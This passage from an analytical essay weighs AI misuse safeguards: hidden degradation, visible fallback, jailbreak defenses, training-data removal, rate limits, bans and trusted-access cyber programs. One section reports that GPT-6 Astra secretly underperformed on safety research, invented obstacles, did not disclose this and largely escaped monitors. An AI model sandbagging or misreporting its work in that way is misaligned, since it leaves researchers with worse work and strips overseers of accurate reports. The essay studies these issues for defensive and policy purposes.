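Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Although this is a small share of all traffic, the effect on those organizations may have been large. If each had sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received degraded answers. The true share was probably lower, because organizations that build AI tend to be heavy users.

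The company said it restricted this work partly because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a written rule does little to stop those most willing to break it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later also cited national security, because the company didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimize their chips.

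These reasons support a restriction, but not hiding it. Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time and leads to more false positives. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it sooner. Users who see a notice that the model has fallen back can quickly and reliably tell that they triggered the filter, though not whether the answer is right. Honest users then know to look elsewhere, but misusers can use the notices to find the filter's boundary.

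The backlash began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. His examples went well beyond the work the card described, but because the safeguard was hidden, researchers could not confirm that their own requests were unaffected.

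Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the release. It apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests about frontier AI would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged security and biology requests did. The company warned that this would cause more false positives, since it could no longer rely on secrecy to keep the safeguard narrow.

thezvi thought this was still the better arrangement, even if the visible safeguard triggered ten times as often. Only 0.03% of requests may get a degraded answer, but many more people will wonder whether theirs was among them, and any odd reply about machine learning will look like sabotage. He also pointed out that every AI company shapes some answers in ways users can't see, for instance by training models to avoid sexual or violent content. That is true, but such training applies to every user, while this safeguard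 gave selected customers worse work without telling them.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more broadly that the hidden safeguard worked, from outside the model, against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. The constitution tells Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. The same technique could make a model less honest on sensitive questions, or less fair to members of one political party, and governments could press companies to use it. Outsiders would struggle to detect such changes. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, an auditor who sends 10,000 typical requests will trigger it about three times. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to make undisclosed changes of this kind, and that they apply their published standards to the whole system as well as to the model.

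### The argument for hidden degradation

The people affected in June were mostly AI developers, who aren't misusers in the ordinary sense. But the same method could target people seeking help with weapons or attacks, and the argument for it would run as follows:

1. Most of the people whom a classifier flags are misusers.
2. They can't tell that their answers are worse.
3. They act on the bad answers instead of rewording their requests or looking elsewhere.
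4. The harm to people flagged by mistake is small enough to accept.

The first premise is doubtful because misusers are rare. The filter in the earlier example flagged 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, it would have to flag fewer than one in 10,000 harmless requests. A hidden filter can come closer to that than a visible one because it needs a smaller margin against probing. But Anthropic hasn't published how many of the requests in its 0.03% came from people doing legitimate work.

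Secrecy also makes a classifier's mistakes harder to correct. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August, it helped people with everyday questions, such as what their lab results meant. Those people had seen the notice and could report the mistake, and Anthropic uses such reports to improve its classifiers. If the degradation had been hidden, they would have received worse health advice without knowing there was anything to report.

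Whether users can tell that an answer is worse depends on how quickly they can check it. Suppose one in five of the formulas the chess club's treasurer receives is normally right, and hidden degradation makes them all wrong. Twenty failures in a row would normally happen about 1% of the time, so after twenty one-minute checks she has good reason to suspect something has changed. The man with the apple tree would need twenty years to collect the same evidence.

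A programmer sees at once when training code crashes, but a poor design choice may only show up as a slightly worse model after a long and expensive training run. Anthropic's hidden safeguard could therefore have worked on some of the requests it targeted, but competent engineers would probably have noticed it on others.

A developer also has to decide whether to disclose the practice. Anthropic disclosed it, so anyone who read the card knew to be suspicious of Fable 5's advice on training models. Keeping it secret would preserve the effect but mislead all the developer's customers about what they were buying.

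Even when misusers act on a secretly degraded answer, it may prevent little more misuse than a refusal would. Suppose a novice would have a 40% chance of success with a model's full help and a 2% chance with only the other resources available. A refusal that the novice can't get around lowers the chance to 2%. A degraded answer that the novice trusts can lower it to zero at best, only two points lower. The greater the uplift from a model, the larger the share of this reduction that a refusal already provides.

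That comparison assumes the refusal keeps working. If a misuser learns from each refusal and eventually gets past the filter, the chance of success rises back toward 40%, and hiding the safeguard could prevent much of that increase. This is the best argument for hidden degradation, and it is close to the reason Anthropic gave. But it applies only to misusers who can't test the answers, because those who can will learn much the same thing from a failed test as from a notice.

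The harm to people flagged by mistake is the most serious problem. Honest users often have good alternatives, such as colleagues or the library's book, but they won't use them if they trust a spoiled answer. The man with the apple tree would have a 50% chance of pruning well with the book, but perhaps only 5% with a spoiled page. If the 10,000 honest users in the example are like him, hiding the degradation causes about 4,500 extra failures. If each of the 99 misusers would have a 2% chance of succeeding elsewhere, hiding it prevents about two successes.

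These figures are invented, and a developer might accept such a trade if each successful misuse could kill thousands of people. But the honest users flagged would include doctors and biologists, whose failures can also lead to deaths. Hidden degradation works best against people who can't check their answers, but it also does the most harm to honest users who can't check. Users who can check quickly can catch the bad answers, so degradation does them little harm and does little to stop misuse.

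Visible fallback avoids most of this damage, because honest users see the notice and know to treat the answer with caution. Misusers see it too, and developers that use visible fallback accept that.

### False answers as a defense

Some researchers have tested defenses that give deliberately wrong answers instead of weaker ones. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) studies attackers who copy an image classifier by sending it many pictures and training their own model on the labels it returns. These attackers usually don't have the original training pictures, so the ones they send look unusual. The defense returns wrong labels for unusual pictures and correct labels for ordinary ones. It cut the accuracy of the copies by up to 40% and reduced accuracy for honest users by less than half a percentage point.

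The assumptions behind the argument for hidden degradation largely hold in that setting. Unusual pictures come mainly from attackers, and an attacker could check the labels only by paying people to look at the pictures, which would defeat the purpose of copying the classifier. Legitimate and malicious questions to a chatbot are much harder to tell apart, because a student and a misuser may ask about the same disease in the same words.

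*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots. Some attackers use a program that keeps rewording a harmful request until a second program judges that the chatbot has complied. The defense returns text that looks like a harmful answer but contains nothing harmful, so the second program wrongly records a success and the search stops. In the researchers' tests, this reduced the attacks' success rate by up to 92%.

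The method makes the attacker's check less reliable by raising the share of wrong answers that pass (*f* in the earlier formula for imperfect checks). An automatic judge only checks whether the text looks harmful, which is much easier than checking whether it would work. But an attacker who runs the answer as a program, or shows it to an expert, has a better check and would soon discover the trick. The defense is therefore most useful against large automated searches, and may do little against a person with one important question and a good way to test the answer.

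An answer that looks harmful but has no usable content is also safer than realistic instructions that contain an error. If a classifier mistakenly flagged a homeowner's honest question about wiring, a deliberate error in the answer could cause a house fire, while a refusal would not.

### Degradation that nobody planned

Models sometimes give worse answers even though no developer decided they should. In some tests, models gave shorter medical advice to people who mentioned their own wrongdoing in passing, even when it was unrelated to the question. The advice was no less accurate, so readers could notice the difference only if they knew what was missing.

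*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a more serious case. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they used it for some kinds of safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and capabilities research in the other. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, and didn't say it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

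The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company didn't find the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. This supports the premise that users can't tell when an answer is degraded, since the company had far better detection tools than any customer. The tasks were also hard, so both versions usually failed, and the researcher could learn almost nothing from a single failure. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, reliably detecting a fall in the success rate from 16% to 10% takes about 500 independent items in each version. OpenAI could run such a comparison because it had matched tasks and a way to grade them.

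OpenAI's own safety researchers received the worse work, which shows that unannounced degradation can affect the wrong people. A researcher who is refused can explain the purpose of the research or use another model, but one who receives weakened work without knowing it may conclude that a good idea has failed.

### Removing knowledge for everyone

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data and give every user the same model, instead of trying to identify which users are honest. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's filters.

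The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. If we treat the score as the chance that one try succeeds, a user who can check answers perfectly needs 1.2 tries on average instead of 1.1. The model's predecessor scored 33%, so general progress between the two models added far more hacking ability than the removal took away.

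The small effect isn't surprising, because much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill. Opus 5 produced working exploits in more than half of the Firefox trials, although Anthropic says that it didn't specifically train the model for security tasks and that this ability probably comes from general improvement. Deleting texts about attacks still leaves the model's knowledge of how programs work, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model's ability to program.

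Removal may be more effective in fields that depend on particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models knew much less about the subject, with no measurable loss of general ability. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the material with up to 300 million tokens of text. But they could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A model with web search may therefore recover some of what its developer removed, if the information is public.

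Removing knowledge from a model also takes it away from honest users, such as a biologist working on vaccines. A verification program can restore it only if the developer also trains an unfiltered model. The biologist may not notice the loss, because a model that lacks a fact doesn't always flag the gap and sometimes generates a plausible substitute. A novice can't tell the substitute from the truth. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing what they left out, as Moonshot did in general terms, and by training the model to flag questions it can't answer.

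## Rate limits, account bans and identity checks

The cyclist who forgot her padlock code could try all twenty of the model's suggestions in twenty seconds. Suppose the list were for her bank card instead, and the cash machine blocked the card after three wrong codes. Her chance of finding the right code would fall from 100% to 15%, even though the list would be just as good and each code just as easy to test. AI developers can limit users in a similar way by capping how many answers they get.

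### How a cap changes the odds

A cap on attempts and a safeguard that lowers *p*, the chance that each attempt is right, strengthen each other. Under a cap of *N* attempts, a user who can check answers perfectly succeeds with chance 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If the chess club's treasurer may ask for only three formulas, each with a 20% chance of being right, she has a 49% chance of getting a right one. If a safeguard also spoils most answers, so that only 2% are right, her chance falls to 6%. With the safeguard but no cap, she could make a hundred attempts and have an 87% chance.

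| Chance that one answer is right | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A cap on attempts does almost nothing when the model nearly always succeeds. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 98% of the time in the Firefox test, so a user would rarely need a second attempt. Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 8.8%, which would give a user with three independent attempts about a 24% chance of success. Caps on exploit requests work best alongside fallback to a weaker model, and they become less useful as that model improves.

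Most caps also reset, so unless the treasurer has a deadline, a cap only delays her. With three attempts a day, she needs two days on average if 20% of the formulas are right and 17 days if 2% are.

Developers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. In response to a single message, a coding agent can write a program, run it and rewrite it many times when it fails, so a cap on messages does little to limit the agent's user. A cap on the model's total work would be stricter. Commercial usage limits are closer to this, but customers can often pay to exceed them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals, explains that subscribers who use up their allowance for the strongest models can continue with paid credits.

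### When requests are the bottleneck

A cap slows only people who would otherwise exceed it. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second. Under a cap of 23 requests a day, they would have needed about seven months to send 5,000. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial averaged 23 prompts a day without such a cap, because they worked at the pace of their experiments, so it would hardly have affected the typical novice.

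Developers can't set a general cap that low, because honest programmers use the same coding tools and also send requests quickly. Developers could instead slow down only the users they suspect. The Frontier Model Forum lists an experimental measure called throttling, in which the system secretly takes longer to reply. If the system flags an honest user by mistake, throttling does less harm than a false answer, because a slow answer can still be right. But throttling would barely delay someone whose lab work already involves waiting for cells to grow.

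When answers take a long time to check, developers have more time to notice a pattern of misuse. The Forum describes how monitoring a user's activity over time can reveal a systematic search for dangerous information even if no single prompt triggers a filter. Suppose a misuser and an honest researcher each send 23 prompts every weekday for eight weeks, or 920 in total. A classifier flags 1% of the misuser's prompts and 0.1% of the researcher's, each independently. A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, because 60% of honest researchers would get at least one. But if the developer reviews every account with five or more flags, it finds about 95% of such misusers and only about one in 400 honest researchers. An attacker who needs only ten requests would almost never reach five flags.

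Even so, if one researcher in 10,000 is a misuser, the review flags more than twenty honest researchers for each misuser. In practice, flags also fall more heavily on some researchers than others, because a virologist's ordinary questions look more suspicious than a botanist's. A person should therefore read the flagged conversations before the company closes an account, so the company must keep records of what users asked. The Forum warns that developers will struggle to identify abusive patterns without violating privacy or flagging harmless research.

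### Bans

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might escalate its response to repeated suspicious requests. The developer first suspends the account temporarily. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. OpenAI uses a milder version of this, temporarily withdrawing certain models from a customer.

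Bans add delay to failed attempts. The treasurer gets four wrong formulas on average before a right one. If each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a ban, and replacing an account takes a week, bans add an average of 2.8 days to ten minutes of work. They would add the same 2.8 days to the five years of the man with the apple tree.

A permanent ban works more like a cap. If each failed attempt leads to one with chance *b*, a user with a perfect check finds a right answer before being banned with chance

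$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}$$

If each attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban, an attacker has a 71% chance of getting a right answer before a ban stops them when one answer in five is right, and a 17% chance when one in fifty is. Bans, like rate limits, are more effective when another safeguard also makes right answers rarer. A permanent ban could also hinder a novice working in a laboratory, who may lose access to the model halfway through a project that needs months of advice.

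A ban is only permanent if the user can't open another account. Clymer and colleagues add identity checks to their example for this reason. A banned novice would find it hard to open a new account and would probably attract suspicion by trying. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people can still get past such checks with stolen identities, or spread their requests over several accounts.

Caps and bans apply only at the company that imposes them, and people who download an open-weight model face neither. OpenAI expected many providers to offer models capable of security work soon, some of them open-weight, when it announced its trusted access program in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). As with refusals, users who can test answers lose the least by switching to a weaker model. Twenty attempts with a model that is right 10% of the time give them about the same chance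 of getting a right answer as three attempts with a model that is right half the time.

### Why trusted access suits security work

Attackers and defenders need the same tests, and a request for security work rarely shows which of them sent it. A hospital's security team runs an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real and again to see whether the patch worked, while an attacker runs the same exploit to get in. They differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has given permission, so companies check both before relaxing their safeguards.

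In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, a filter hindered the attacker and the defender equally, so the attacker's chance of success stayed at 39%. If the company exempts the defender from the filter and the defender again repairs 90% of the flaws, the attacker's chance falls to 22%. If the attacker also obtains an exemption, the chance returns to 39%.

OpenAI calls its program Daybreak and Anthropic calls its own the Cyber Verification Program. The table shows their tiers in late 2026.

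| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, confirming flaws, testing patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research, with specialized models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks |
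| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Writing exploits, attacking systems with the owner's permission |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Which requests the models complete depends heavily on the user's access tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Red members, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes obstacles to routine defensive work but leaves the most dangerous requests almost as restricted as they are for ordinary users.

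OpenAI is most cautious with its newest models. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue members. Even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the specialized model the company introduced in November.

### Who qualifies, and who watches them

An individual who wants Defense Access from Anthropic needs a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. The company aims to decide within two days. Open-source maintainers can apply this way, so even a project with no staff can get some help. Red Team Access requires more evidence. For example, a small testing firm without recognized credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications.

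OpenAI requires individual members to have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. The key makes it harder for someone to steal the account and misuse the member's privileges under the member's name, but it doesn't show that the member is honest.

Companies keep monitoring approved members because an identity check can't show what a person intends to do. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says that the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Some requests from approved members are still blocked, delayed or sent to a weaker model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests something risky.

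Anthropic normally keeps members' data and has people review automated safety flags, although some organizations are exempt from data retention. It prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data at every tier, and the program leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place.

### Exclusion and privacy

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, an early version of its strongest security model, while OpenAI was opening its own program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. He had a commercial reason to say this, but small organizations do have software to defend. The two programs have since become more alike. Anthropic now accepts individuals for Defense Access,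 while OpenAI reserves Red access for organizations, with a few exceptions.

Some defenders still can't get access. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says its support staff can neither overturn a failed identity check nor give details about why it failed. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether somebody could force an organization to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Such rules may keep a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it, but they also exclude defenders because of where they work or whom they serve. The Frontier Model Forum adds that identity checks can exclude people with legitimate reasons to stay anonymous.

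Identity checks can also go wrong. After OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue members and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

The sharpest public dispute has been over members' data. In late October 2026, OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, including its safeguards against misuse, even if they had opted out of sharing. CyberScoop reports that users were angry because they feared OpenAI would use their work to train models that would compete with their businesses. Matin replied that members could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

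That distinction is reasonable, but members have to trust the company to respect it. Security researchers may be working on unpatched flaws, so a leak of their conversations could help attackers. But without these records, the company would find it much harder to spot members who abuse the program. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would partly address this concern.

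These burdens are easier to justify while the restricted models are better than anything a misuser can download. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes this "defender's window" as limited. Once equally good open-weight models exist, identity checks will still inconvenience honest users but will no longer keep much capability from misusers.

### Estimating how much safeguards delay misuse

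A developer can assess whether all these obstacles together are enough by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse, one based on the model not being capable enough to cause serious harm and the other on safeguards keeping a capable model's risk low.

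Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote an example of the second kind, following the Institute's five-step guidance. A developer first states which misusers and harms concern it, then describes its safeguards. The third and fourth steps cover testing before and after release, and the fifth assembles the evidence into an argument.

In the example, paid testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each one takes. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their score, because a real ban would interrupt the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the time for methods that would be illegal to try.

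The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*<sub>*T*</sub> describes how long misusers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* without the model and with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the uplift. The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. If a project needs *r* requests and a user can use *Q* answers a day, it takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past them.

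Suppose 100 people each want to restore an old clock, and a developer has made its model refuse questions about clocks. Restoring one takes 90 days without the model, 30 days with its full help, and 60 days if the person also has to deal with refusals and bans. Everyone who persists long enough succeeds. Fifty people would persist for at least 30 days, including ten who would persist for at least 60 and five who would persist for at least 90. Five people would therefore succeed without the model. The unrestricted model would add 45 successes, and the safeguarded model would add five.

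That result depends heavily on how long people persist. If 25 of them would last 60 days, instead of ten, the safeguarded model adds 20 successes. Nobody has good data on how long misusers persist, so the method relies on experts' estimates. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

The method also makes checking easier than it is for many misusers. Testers can submit an answer every five minutes and learn how good it is, much as an attacker learns by running an exploit, but a novice in a laboratory gets no such feedback. Clymer and colleagues considered penalizing wrong submissions, which they describe as more realistic because a real novice would lose time on bad information. But testers may already know some of the answers, and it is more cautious not to penalize them. For laboratory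 biology, the feedback probably leads the method to overestimate how quickly a novice could get usable help.

### How quickly a developer has to respond

Safeguards can also fail after a model's release, for example when someone publishes a new way around them. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that keeps testing its safeguards and allows itself one month to repair them or restrict access. In their example simulation, the risk passes the acceptable limit three months after a method that defeats all the safeguards appears, because misusers still need time to complete their projects. Slow laboratory work therefore gives the developer time to respond, even if its filter has stopped working.

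Software attacks may leave no time to ban an attacker before the harm is done. Anthropic's response to the 2025 espionage campaign took ten days. That would be quick against an eight-week laboratory project, but an attacker can test an exploit in seconds and use it the same day. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

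A simpler approach is to set a minimum standard for every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organization FAR.AI, proposes that safeguards withstand a base set of well-known bypass techniques and combinations of them. This is less demanding than a full safety case, which also requires detailed modeling of the risks. FAR.AI says meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that a model is secure, since the standard leaves out some techniques and kinds of harm.
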